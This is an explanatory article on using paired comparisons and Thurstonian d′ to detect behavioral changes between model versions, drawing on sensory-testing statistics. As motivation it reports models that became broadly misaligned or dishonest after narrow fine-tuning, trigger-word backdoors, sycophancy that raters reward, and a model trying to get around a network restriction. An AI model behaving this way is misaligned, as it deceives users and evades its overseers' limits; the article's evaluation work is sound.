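# What paired comparisons of model versions can and cannot detect about behavioral change

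## What is a paired comparison of two model versions, and what is it asked to detect?

In a paired comparison of two model versions, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses between them. One answer comes from a language model before an update (the old version) and the other from the model after it (the new version). The two models are called a version pair. The rater may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. After many such choices, the tester calculates the win rate, which is the share of comparisons the new version won. Developers like the method because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, has no answer key to score against.

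A win rate well above one half is decent evidence that people will prefer the new version. An update should also change only what its developers meant to change, and they can take a win rate near one half as a sign that it did. Ruling out unintended changes demands much more of the test, and it is the use that matters for safety.

### Why an update can change more than its makers intended

Most updates involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers look more like the examples. The model uses the same weights for every subject, so adjusting them for one purpose can also change its answers on unrelated subjects.

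*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-known comparison. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans, in 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The broad change did not appear when the model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code but the users in the training examples asked for it openly, for instance for teaching, so the code alone cannot explain the change.

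*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that the training draws on a persona the model already contained, represented by a few directions in its internal activity. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. This is good causal evidence for this one effect. Earlier training can also influence what fine-tuning changes. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), earlier training on documents could tie two behaviors to the same character, so that later fine-tuning on one also brought out the other.

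Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which then fell for scammers more easily in a simulated retail business and negotiated worse deals.

Reading the training data beforehand is not a reliable way to predict how a model's behavior will change. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but change behavior in some unrelated way. On a sample of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. The search favored data with hard-to-foresee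 effects, so people may well do better on everyday training data, but 63% is too low to justify skipping a check of the finished model.

Developers could make that check with fixed benchmarks, but Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that a benchmark measures only the qualities its designers picked in advance. Many behavioral tests also reduce an answer to a single "yes" or "no", and two versions can agree on that word while they differ in how they hedge or justify it. Paired comparisons are attractive for this purpose because a rater who sees two full answers side by side can in principle notice any difference between them, though the rater's vote may not record everything they notice.

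### One comparison, step by step

The tester draws a prompt from a collection, ideally one that resembles real use, and each version generates an answer. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and picks among them partly at random, so the same version usually answers the same prompt differently on a second run. Software places the two answers side by side, hides which version wrote each one, and randomizes which appears on the left, as in *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for interface design. The rater reads both and votes.

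Anyone can try this on Arena, a public website that ranks models by such votes. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user types a prompt, sees two anonymous answers, votes, and only then learns the models' names. When the site was called LMArena, it also told users that they might find the two answers tied or both not good enough. A developer can check an update by running the same procedure on two versions of one model with their own set of prompts.

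A paired comparison needs a rule for counting ties, and papers use different ones. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) counts a tie, or a vote of "both bad", as half a win for each side. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) leaves ties out of the win rate and reports them separately. When two versions are very similar, the choice of rule can change the win rate considerably. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the new version wins 6, loses 4 and ties 90. Counting ties as half-wins gives a win rate of 51%, and dropping them gives 60%. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rate. A tie also doesn't show whether behavior changed, since the rater may have seen no difference between the answers, or may have seen a clear difference and thought them equally good.

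Some reports give the outcome in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. Anthropic cites a lead of about 121 points for Opus 4.8 over a competitor's model on a set of professional tasks, which corresponds to a win rate of 66.7%.

### Telling a change from chance

Because each answer is a random draw, a model's behavior on a prompt is a probability distribution over possible answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) gives this as its main objection to the common practice of comparing one output with another. Pope and colleagues likewise define the effect of an update as the difference between two distributions of answers over matched prompts.

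A single pair of answers can suggest a change where there is none. If a model that flatters the user in 30% of its answers to some prompt is compared with itself, one answer will flatter and the other will not in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A single pair can also miss a real change. The insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions selected to bring them out, so a rater who saw one answer to such a question would have found nothing to object to four times in five.

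Testers therefore make many comparisons and check whether luck could explain the total. Suppose the new version wins 60 of 100, with no ties. If each version were equally likely to win each comparison (the null hypothesis), one or the other would win 60 or more 5.7% of the time. Before the test, the tester sets a significance level, which is the risk they will accept of a false alarm (announcing a difference that does not exist). This level is usually 5%, so 60 wins fall just short, and 61 would have been enough.

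The opposite error is a miss, where the test fails to detect a difference that exists. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size. If the new version's true win rate is 60%, a test with 100 comparisons will reach the required 61 wins only about 46% of the time. It would miss the difference more than half the time, even though a difference that size is quite large for a small update. The calculation also assumes independent judgments. If the 100 votes come from a few raters or a few prompts, they carry less information than 100 independent votes would.

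With 1,000 comparisons, 532 wins would be significant, a win rate of just 53.2%. In *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a review of methods for testing food, Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) warn that significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference, and does not show how large the difference is. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, argues from large collections of human votes that inconclusive comparisons often reflect too few judgments and are not evidence that two models are equivalent.

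The null hypothesis concerns only the win rate, not the distributions of answers that matter for the safety question. If two versions have identical distributions and raters judge their answers in random order, the win rate will be 50%. But a 50% win rate doesn't show that the distributions are identical, no matter how many votes raters cast. For example, if an update makes every answer much shorter, and half the raters like short answers while the other half dislike them, the win rate stays at 50% even though the behavior has changed on every prompt.

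### Four kinds of change

How much a paired comparison can reveal depends a good deal on how the change is spread across prompts. An update may shift behavior slightly on nearly every prompt. A slight change of tone is the typical case. Anthropic reports that people who tried early snapshots of Opus 4.8 complained of excessive hedging and a colder tone. Each comparison then provides a little information about the change. If raters choose the new version 52 times in 100 because of it, a test with enough votes will detect it.

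A large shift on a few prompts, by contrast, may barely change the win rate. If the new version gives a dreadful answer that raters always reject on one prompt in a hundred, and is unchanged elsewhere, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Some behaviors are even rarer. Anthropic's monitoring detected Opus 4.8 trying to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 1,000. Raters may easily recognize such a behavior, but a sample of that size probably won't include it.

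Raters may also like a change that makes the model worse. The standard example is flattery, or more generally sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs at the expense of accuracy. If an update makes the model more sycophantic and raters like it, the win rate rises and the developer wrongly concludes that the model has improved. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in that conclusion. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

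The last kind is a shift that appears only over a long conversation or under a special condition. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Some of their models also gave more misaligned answers when a question required a reply formatted like the training data. Anthropic tests separately for "character drift", the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. A comparison built from single questions in ordinary wording will not detect any of these shifts, however many votes are collected.

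The four kinds overlap, and one update can cause several of them. For example, a hidden trigger word causes a large shift on very few prompts, but a tester sees no shift unless the test prompts happen to include that word.

### The same problem in food and drink

Brewers and food manufacturers faced a version of this problem when they replaced an ingredient or installed new equipment and needed to know whether the product still tasted the same. One method they used was the triangle test, in which a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* traces its first use to whiskeys and beers, and The Oxford Companion to Beer's *Triangular taste test* puts the earliest recorded use at the Carlsberg breweries in 1923. By mid-century, paired tests were also common. In *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food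 Quality*, a review for the US Department of Agriculture, Dawson and Harris (1951) describe judges who had to say which of two meat samples was more tender. They warn that everyone will name a choice, even people who have none, and that a retest may reverse it.

Much of this carries over to language models. Wichchukit and O'Mahony note that a taster's perception varies with saliva, adaptation and memory, and that the samples themselves may be uneven. Similarly, a rater's attention varies, and a model's sampled answers vary a great deal. A new recipe usually changes every bottle, so the analogy fits best when a new model version behaves slightly differently on nearly every prompt. It fits poorly when the change affects only one prompt in ten thousand.

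The food scientists also found that they could not compare raw counts of correct choices between tests, because a guesser is right one time in three in a triangle test and one time in two in a paired test. They therefore adopted d′ (d-prime), a measure of difference that does not depend on the test. It is the distance between two products on a perceived scale, measured in standard deviations of the perception.

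## How does Thurstone's model turn choices into the size of a difference?

Converting a count of choices into a distance such as d′ requires a model of how raters choose. The psychologist Louis L. Thurstone proposed the model that testers still use in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927). He assumed that each stimulus makes a slightly different impression every time, and that these impressions vary more for some stimuli than for others. Other psychologists at the time explained a judgment by the gap between two stimuli and the person's general ability to tell stimuli apart.

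Suppose a rater has to say which of two answers flatters the user more, and picks the one that gives the stronger impression of flattery. If the new version flatters a little more on average, the rater will usually pick its answer. But now and then the old version's answer will make an unusually strong impression, and the rater will pick it instead, perhaps with confidence.

The model works for any attribute that people can judge as "more" or "less". Thurstone applied it to the excellence of handwriting, which has no physical measure, so it can also be applied to flattery, hedging or coldness. In a preference test, the attribute is how much the rater likes the answer, so d′ measures how much more the rater likes one version's answers than the other's.

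### From a win rate to d′

Call the strength of the impression X_old for an answer from the old version and X_new for one from the new version. In the simplest case both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with means μ_old and μ_new and the same standard deviation σ. The scale has no natural unit, so σ serves as the unit:

d′ = (μ_new − μ_old) / σ

The rater chooses the new version whenever X_new − X_old is greater than zero. This difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ_new − μ_old. The variances of independent quantities add up, so its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ² and its standard deviation is √2 × σ. The mean of the difference therefore lies d′/√2 standard deviations above zero, which gives

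P(choose new) = Φ(d′/√2)

P(choose new) is the expected win rate. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

*Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives this formula as the psychometric function of the directional test, which converts d′ into the probability of a correct choice. In a directional test, or 2-AFC (two-alternative forced choice), the rater says which item has more of a named attribute. Tests that don't name the attribute, such as the triangle test, use different psychometric functions.

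To calculate d′ from a win rate, the tester inverts the formula: d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(win rate). Suppose a developer has deliberately trained a new version to flatter more, and raters correctly pick it as the more flattering one in 76 of 100 comparisons. Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.706, so d′ is 1.00. If they pick it in 56 of 100, Φ⁻¹(0.56) is 0.151 and d′ is 0.21. In a real check, nobody knows beforehand which version flatters more, so the new version's win rate may fall below half. In that case d′ is negative, which means that the old version has more of the attribute.

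The estimate of d′ is rough with only 100 comparisons. When 56 of the 100 choices favor one version, the standard error is about 0.18 by Christensen's method. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Food scientists have rules of thumb for interpreting d′. Bi and Kuesten (2025), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, describe a d′ between 0.5 and 1 as a slight difference that not everyone will notice consistently, and a d′ above 2 as a large one. They add that no single value counts as meaningful in every application. By these rules a d′ of 0.2 would matter little in food testing, but it may matter for safety. If the impressions follow a bell curve and the whole curve moves up by 0.2 standard deviations, the share more than three standard deviations above the old mean roughly doubles, from 0.13% to 0.26%. Real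 answers may not follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

### Bradley-Terry, Elo and ties

Most rankings of language models use the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) writes both models as P = F(difference in worth), where P is the probability that one option is chosen over the other. F is the normal curve in Thurstone's model and the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry. Elo scores are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores, and a lead of D points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

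| d′ | Expected win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 99 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 200 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 427 |

The choice between the two curves hardly matters for small differences. With either curve, the 121-point lead that Anthropic cites for Opus 4.8 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Cattelan measures worth in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions, so multiplying those values by √2 gives d′.

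None of these scales has a zero point. As Cattelan notes, two people can give identical sets of preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, two versions can have a d′ of zero for flattery even if both flatter a great deal.

The model also offers a better way to handle ties than counting them as half-wins or dropping them. Cattelan describes extensions in which the rater declares a tie whenever the two impressions differ by less than a threshold, and the tester estimates that threshold along with the difference between the versions. In the earlier example of 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties, counting ties as half-wins gives a d′ of 0.04, dropping them gives 0.36, and the threshold model gives 0.14. None of these figures is reliable, because ten decided comparisons are far too few.

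### Where the variation comes from

With language models, σ includes variation from the rater's wavering attention and the random sampling of answers. It also includes any differences between raters' standards and between prompts, since the gap between the versions may be wide on one prompt and absent on the next.

d′ therefore depends on the raters and prompts in the test as well as on the two versions. Thurstone expected practice to make people's impressions less variable, so that they would choose correctly more often even if the two stimuli seemed no further apart. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) builds a similar idea into the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the gap between two models by a sensitivity specific to each LLM judge. A gap that gives a 76% win rate with one judge would give only 64% with a judge half as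 sensitive. If a developer changes the judge between two updates, the two values of d′ are not comparable.

Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of d′ more precise without changing the true d′. Combining several readings of the same pair into one recorded choice reduces σ, which increases d′. Suppose half the variance of an impression comes from the judge's momentary fluctuation and half from the random sampling of answers. If the judge reads each pair many times and the majority decides, a d′ of 0.20 becomes 0.28 and the win rate rises from 55.6% to 57.9%.

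How precise the estimate can become depends on what the tester collects more of. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derived a formula for the variance of an average score when LLM judges grade answers one at a time. Adapted to differences between two versions, and leaving aside a correction for small pools of judges, it reads

variance of the average difference = V_prompt/n + V_answer/(n × m) + V_rater/K + V_reading/(n × m × K)

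where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of answer pairs per prompt and K is the number of raters, each of whom judges every pair. V_prompt is the variance in the true gap from prompt to prompt, and V_answer comes from the random sampling of answers. V_rater is lasting disagreement among raters about which version has more of the attribute. V_reading is momentary fluctuation and anything else left over. More prompts shrink every term except V_rater/K, which only more raters can reduce.

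Random sampling of answers often contributes a large part of the total noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that sampling usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. When two training runs started from the same checkpoint, as the versions in an update often do, the standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of that from sampling. In that case, averaging several answers per question would make much smaller differences detectable. A tester can reduce the noise from questions by adding prompts, which increases n, so this noise is irreducible, as Wang calls it, only when the set of questions is fixed. If the tester cares only about a fixed list, such as a set of known dangerous requests, the noise from questions does not count.

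Rerunning the same judge is usually a poor use of money. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three chatbots and had the same panel of three LLM judges grade each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between gradings of one set. Scores also vary more between judges than between runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread across three judges was two to four times the spread across ten runs of a single judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance on 141 safety questions to the panel of judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

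Disagreement between judges can add far more variance than all the other sources combined. When one judge graded GPT-5.2's answers to 80 questions in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the choice of judge contributed 0.34 to the variance of the average score, while the questions, the sampling and the residual noise together contributed about 0.016.

These figures come from judges who graded answers one at a time. Paired comparison removes much of the problem, because a strict judge is strict with both answers and the strictness cancels out. V_rater contains only what is left, such as one judge's liking for the new version's style. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how reliably a single judge could tell systems apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one-by-one scores from a pool of nine judges, reliability on the benchmark MT-Bench could not rise above 0.60 however many prompts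 the tester added, while the limit with paired comparisons was 0.986.

The high reliability of the paired result supports the method, but it may not fully carry over to two versions of one model. Reliability was high because judges disagreed little relative to the differences between the 11 systems compared, and two versions may differ much less. In the one-by-one data, Anand found that differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four prompt sets when the comparison included only current frontier models. A second judge is therefore still a sensible precaution for a small update.

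### Where the assumptions fail for text

The formula for d′ assumes that the rater judges along one dimension, that the rater's impressions of the two versions vary equally, and that judgments are independent. All three assumptions can fail when the rater compares text.

Answers differ in many ways, and a rater may judge by tone on one prompt and by accuracy on the next. Telling raters which attribute to judge helps, but even "flattery" can mean praise for the user or agreement with a false claim. If raters switch attributes from one pair of versions to another, their choices may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale can represent.

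A single d′ also does not show how a change is spread across prompts. A win rate of 56% can come from a d′ of 0.2 on every prompt, or from an update that always wins on 12 prompts in 100 and changes nothing on the other 88, where it wins half the time (12 + 44 = 56). To tell these cases apart, the tester has to sample several pairs of answers on each prompt and compute each prompt's win rate.

Thurstone considered the assumption of equal variances reasonable for uniform stimuli such as lifted weights, but expected it to fail for handwriting and English compositions. A language model's answers are more like compositions than weights. Comparing only two versions cannot reveal whether the assumption fails, because the test gives one observed proportion for two unknowns, the distance between the means and the ratio of the spreads. By Thurstone's count, it takes four stimuli, all compared with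 one another, to have as many observations as unknowns. A developer who wants to estimate the spreads could add two earlier snapshots of the model to the comparison.

Independence can fail within a pair of answers because the same rater reads both and both respond to the same prompt, so the rater's impressions of them tend to rise and fall together. Thurstone's corrected equation for this case, with equal variances and a correlation r, gives the difference a standard deviation of σ × √(2 − 2r) instead of σ × √2. If r is 0.5, a true distance of one standard deviation produces a win rate of 84%, and the usual formula returns a d′ of 1.41. The correlation makes the test more sensitive, which is a good reason to use matched prompts, but the resulting d′ isn't comparable with one from a test where the two versions answered different prompts.

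Separate votes can also depend on each other if they come from the same person, as Cattelan points out, or concern the same answer. Shaik and colleagues had nine scores per chatbot but only three independent sets of answers, so they based their margins of error on those three sets. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the margin was ±1.11 percentage points. Treating the nine scores as independent would have given about ±0.32, overstating the precision more than threefold.

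### Unequal spread in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal variances on language models. Signal detection theory uses the same mathematics as Thurstone's model to separate an observer's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say "yes". The study treated three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as observers and had them answer 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), for 168,000 trials in all. For each answer, Cacioli recorded the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own words, then compared the distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

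The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. The main estimate of the ratio of the incorrect spread to the correct spread was 0.52 to 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions and 0.77 to 0.87 for the model without such training. A typical value in studies of human memory is about 0.80. The size of the difference is less certain, because a second way of fitting the data gave a ratio of 1.17 for the untrained model in a condition where the main estimate was 0.78, and Cacioli reports that the distributions depart somewhat from a bell curve.

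The models in this study did not judge pairs of answers, and the two distributions belonged to right and wrong answers, not to an old and a new version. The study therefore can't supply a correction for an LLM judge's d′. It does make equal variances a poor default assumption, and the consequences are easy to calculate. If the spreads are σ_old and σ_new, the usual formula returns

(μ_new − μ_old) / √((σ_old² + σ_new²)/2)

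This quantity, which signal detection theorists call d_a, is still a distance, but it is measured in units of an average of the two spreads. If the standard deviation of the new version's impressions is 1.75 times that of the old version's, a calculated d′ of 0.20 is a shift of about 0.29 of the old version's standard deviation.

More seriously, a change in spread alone does not affect the win rate. Suppose an update leaves average flattery where it was but doubles its standard deviation. Raters will pick each version as the more flattering half the time, so d′ is zero. Yet the share of answers more than two old standard deviations above the mean rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. A developer could catch this by also having raters score the answers on a scale and comparing the spread of the two versions' scores.

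Two other results bear on whether d′ is the same across tests. Cacioli also gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions, and the resulting d′ differed from the confidence-based estimate by 1.9 units on average. Near-perfect scores on the multiple-choice questions explain part of the gap, and choosing among options is easier than producing an answer. Changing the temperature also changed how well the confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones. It would be prudent to keep an LLM judge's temperature and test format fixed from one update to the next.

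### More than one dimension

Multivariate versions of Thurstone's model replace the single scale with a space of several dimensions. Each stimulus produces random points around a mean position, and a covariance matrix describes how far the points scatter in each direction and whether the dimensions vary together. The scatter can differ between stimuli as well as between directions.

Suppose an update makes answers one standard deviation warmer and one standard deviation less accurate, and that the two qualities vary independently. A rater who weights them equally will choose each version half the time, so d′ for preference is zero. Yet the versions are √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations apart in the two-dimensional space of warmth and accuracy. A directional question about accuracy would give a d′ of 1 in favor of the old version.

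Fitting the model in more than one dimension has been slow because the probability of a correct response generally has no simple formula and must be calculated again and again. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem for the triangle test and for the duo-trio test, in which a person picks the item that matches a reference. The researchers showed that stretching, rotating or shifting the whole space leaves the probability unchanged, so they could discard many of the variables. For the triangle test in two dimensions, this reduces 10 variables to 4, and a small neural network can then approximate this probability. On 6,000 color judgments by one person, the fit took 0.3 seconds, compared with about 44 minutes for the earlier method, and was more accurate.

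When both stimuli scatter in the same way, the duo-trio result depends, for a given number of dimensions, on a single number:

r = (μ_y − μ_x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_y − μ_x)

Here μ_x and μ_y are the mean positions of the two stimuli, and Σ is their shared covariance matrix. In one dimension, r is d′ squared. With more dimensions, r gives a shift more weight in directions where impressions vary little. A small but very consistent change of tone could therefore count for more than a large change in length, if length already varies a lot.

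Faster software would not be enough to apply this to language models. Colors vary along at most three dimensions, and the experimenter knows the coordinates of every color on the screen. But there is no agreed list of the dimensions along which models' answers differ, so an update may change the answers along a dimension the tester left out.

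## Should raters be asked what differs, or only whether something differs?

A developer who checks an update for side effects often doesn't know which attribute to ask raters about. The developer could ask only whether anything differs, but raters then miss most small changes. Naming an attribute makes the test much more sensitive to changes in that attribute, but the test then can't detect changes in any others. Food scientists have studied this choice for decades, and their tests and formulas largely apply to model answers.

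### The tests on model answers

Suppose the developer suspects that the new version flatters users more. They could use any of these tests, with all the answers in a trial responding to the same prompt:

| Test | What the rater gets | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | One answer from each version | Which flatters the user more? |
| 3-AFC | Two answers from the old version, one from the new | Which flatters the user most? |
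| Specified tetrad | Two answers from each version | Which two flatter the user most? |
| Triangle | Two answers from one version, one from the other | Which is the odd one out? |
| Duo-trio | A reference answer from one version, then one answer from each | Which comes from the same version as the reference? |
| Unspecified tetrad | Two answers from each version | Which answers belong together, in two pairs? |
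| Same-different | Two answers, from one version or from both | Do they come from the same version? |
| A-not-A | One answer, after studying examples from the old version | Does it come from the old version? |

The 2-AFC, 3-AFC and specified tetrad are directional tests, which name the attribute raters should judge. The triangle, duo-trio, unspecified tetrad and same-different tests don't name an attribute. An A-not-A test doesn't name one either, but raters who study examples of both versions can learn what to look for.

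Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, names two advantages of the triangle test. Raters can use any difference they notice, and the tester only needs to know where the samples came from to mark each choice right or wrong. A directional test, such as asking raters which version flatters more, lacks the second advantage when nobody knows the correct answer.

The same difference produces many more correct choices in some tests than in others. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* gives worked examples in which d′ is always about 1. The last column below adds the expected share of correct choices at a d′ of 0.2, calculated from the psychometric functions.

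| Test | Chance level | Correct in 100 trials, d′ about 1 | Variance of the estimated d′ | Expected correct, d′ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76 | 0.038 | 55.6% |
| 3-AFC | 33.3% | 64 | 0.028 | 39.1% |
| Specified tetrad | 16.7% | 46 | 0.021 | 21.5% |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 42 | 0.099 | 33.7% |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58 | 0.114 | 50.4% |
| Unspecified tetrad | 33.3% | 49 | 0.033 | 34.1% |

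The variance is the square of the standard error, so at a d′ of 1 the triangle test needs about 2.6 times as many trials as the 2-AFC for an equally precise estimate, and the duo-trio needs about three times as many. The specified tetrad has the lowest variance per trial, but raters must read four answers per trial. For a fixed amount of reading, the 2-AFC gives the most precise estimate of the six tests.

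By these figures, the unspecified tetrad is the best of the tests that don't name an attribute. Its variance is less than half that of the triangle test, even after allowing for the extra answer. *Discrimination methods* (2018), a newsletter article from the British food research company Campden BRI, also notes that the tetrad can require fewer participants than the triangle. In *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*, Bi and Kuesten (2020) name low power as a weakness of the older triangle and duo-trio tests and propose paired versions that perform about as well as the unspecified tetrad.

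### The paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators

Tasters given three samples can be asked to pick the odd one out (the triangle test) or the strongest (the 3-AFC). Both tests can use the same three samples, and a guesser is right a third of the time in either. Yet with a d′ of 1, people are right 64 times out of 100 in the 3-AFC and 42 in the triangle test. Some tasters who cannot pick out the odd sample can still say which is strongest, which the statistician N. T. Gridgeman called the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators.

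Jan Frijters, a Dutch psychologist, resolved the paradox by working out how people use their impressions in each task. *Obituary* (2022), a notice of his death in *Chemical Senses*, explains that the 3-AFC is easier because people already know whether the target is stronger or weaker than the other two samples.

Suppose a rater's impressions of flattery are 2 and 5 for two answers from the old version and 6 for the answer from the new one. The rater correctly picks the 6 when asked which answer flatters most. But when asked for the odd one out, the rater looks for the answer farthest from the others and wrongly picks the 2, because the 5 and 6 are close together. Only the decision rule has changed, not the impressions. Christensen calls the rule for directional tests "skimming" and the less effective rule for unspecified tests "comparison of distances".

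If this explanation is right, both tests should give the same d′ when each is calculated with its own formula. Frijters checked this with 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who smelled paper strips dipped in a scented chemical. Each set of three strips contained a standard concentration and one of six others, and on separate occasions the employees picked the odd, the strongest or the weakest strip. At the highest concentration, they found the odd strip 57% of the time, the strongest 78% and the weakest 72%.

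The formulas removed most of this gap. For each tenfold increase in concentration, d′ rose by 3.90 when people looked for the odd strip and by an average of 3.56 when they looked for the strongest or weakest, a difference that was not statistically significant. But each percentage was based on only 54 or 108 judgments, so the results are also compatible with a true gap of nearly 30%. They support the explanation well but don't establish that d′ is exactly the same in both tests.

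### The formulas for the triangle and duo-trio tests

Write x₁ and x₂ for the impressions of two answers from the old version and y for the impression of an answer from the new one. In a 3-AFC test the rater is right if y is greater than both x₁ and x₂. In a triangle test, the rater is right if x₁ and x₂ are the closest pair:

|x₁ − x₂| < |x₁ − y| and |x₁ − x₂| < |x₂ − y|

This means that y must lie more than one and a half times as far from the midpoint of x₁ and x₂ as they lie from each other. With independent, normally distributed impressions of equal variance, Christensen gives the probability as

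P(correct, triangle) = 2 ∫₀^∞ φ(z) [Φ(a − √3 × z) + Φ(−a − √3 × z)] dz

Here a is d′ × √(2/3), and φ is the standard normal density. The variable z stands for the gap between x₁ and x₂, and the integral averages over all possible sizes of this gap. One Φ term covers the cases where y lies far enough above both x₁ and x₂, and the second covers the cases where it lies far enough below them.

The duo-trio formula is simpler and can be derived in a few lines. Let x₁ be the reference, x₂ the other answer from the same version and y the answer from the new version. The rater is right if x₂ is closer to the reference than y is. Squaring both distances and rearranging gives the condition

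(y − x₂) × (y + x₂ − 2x₁) > 0

The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. With σ as the unit, both factors have mean d′, their variances are 2 and 6, and they are independent. Therefore

P(correct, duo-trio) = Φ(d′/√2) Φ(d′/√6) + [1 − Φ(d′/√2)] [1 − Φ(d′/√6)]

For a d′ of 1, the two Φ values are 0.760 and 0.658, which gives a result of 0.58, as in Bi and Kuesten's example. About 8 percentage points of this come from trials in which both factors are negative, so the rater is right even though the new version's answer made the weaker impression.

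### Why small changes almost disappear

In an unspecified test, the share of correct choices doesn't depend on whether the new version flatters more or less than the old one, so a d′ of 0.2 and a d′ of −0.2 produce the same share. The psychometric function is therefore symmetric around zero, and a smooth symmetric curve must be flat at its center. The 2-AFC curve instead passes through 50% at a steady slope and falls below 50% when the old version has more of the attribute.

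Near zero, the gain over chance is approximately

2-AFC and 3-AFC: 0.28 × d′

triangle and duo-trio: 0.092 × d′²

unspecified tetrad: 0.184 × d′²

Halving d′ halves raters' margin over chance in a directional test but cuts it to a quarter in an unspecified one. At a d′ of 0.2, raters beat chance by 5.6 percentage points in the 2-AFC but by only 0.4 in the triangle or duo-trio, and few studies are large enough to detect a margin that small. A chance-level result in a triangle test is therefore very weak evidence that an update changed nothing.

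These figures assume that the rater compares the answers along a single dimension. Text varies in many ways that have nothing to do with the update, and this makes an unspecified test weaker still. The duo-trio formula of Greengard and colleagues for any number of dimensions shows by how much:

P(correct, duo-trio) = P(χ²_k(λ₁) > χ²_k(λ₀))

where λ₁ = r(2 + √3)/6 and λ₀ = r(2 − √3)/6

Here k is the number of dimensions, and r is the squared distance between the versions, measured in standard deviations. The expression χ²_k(λ) is a noncentral chi-squared variable, the sum of k squared normal variables with variance 1 whose squared means add up to λ.

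Suppose the versions differ only in flattery, by one standard deviation, so that r is 1. A rater who considers only flattery gets 58% right. If the rater also compares the answers on nine irrelevant dimensions and weights all ten equally, the formula gives 53.5%, and with 99 irrelevant dimensions it gives about 51%. Raters asked a 2-AFC question about flattery would still choose correctly 76% of the time, provided they considered only flattery. Real raters don't weight every dimension equally, but the calculation shows how much telling them what to ignore can help.

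### Where raters draw the line

In a forced-choice test, the rater has to pick one of the answers shown. In an A-not-A or same-different test, they can give the same reply every time, so the results also depend on how readily they say "old version" or "different". This tendency is called response bias in signal detection theory.

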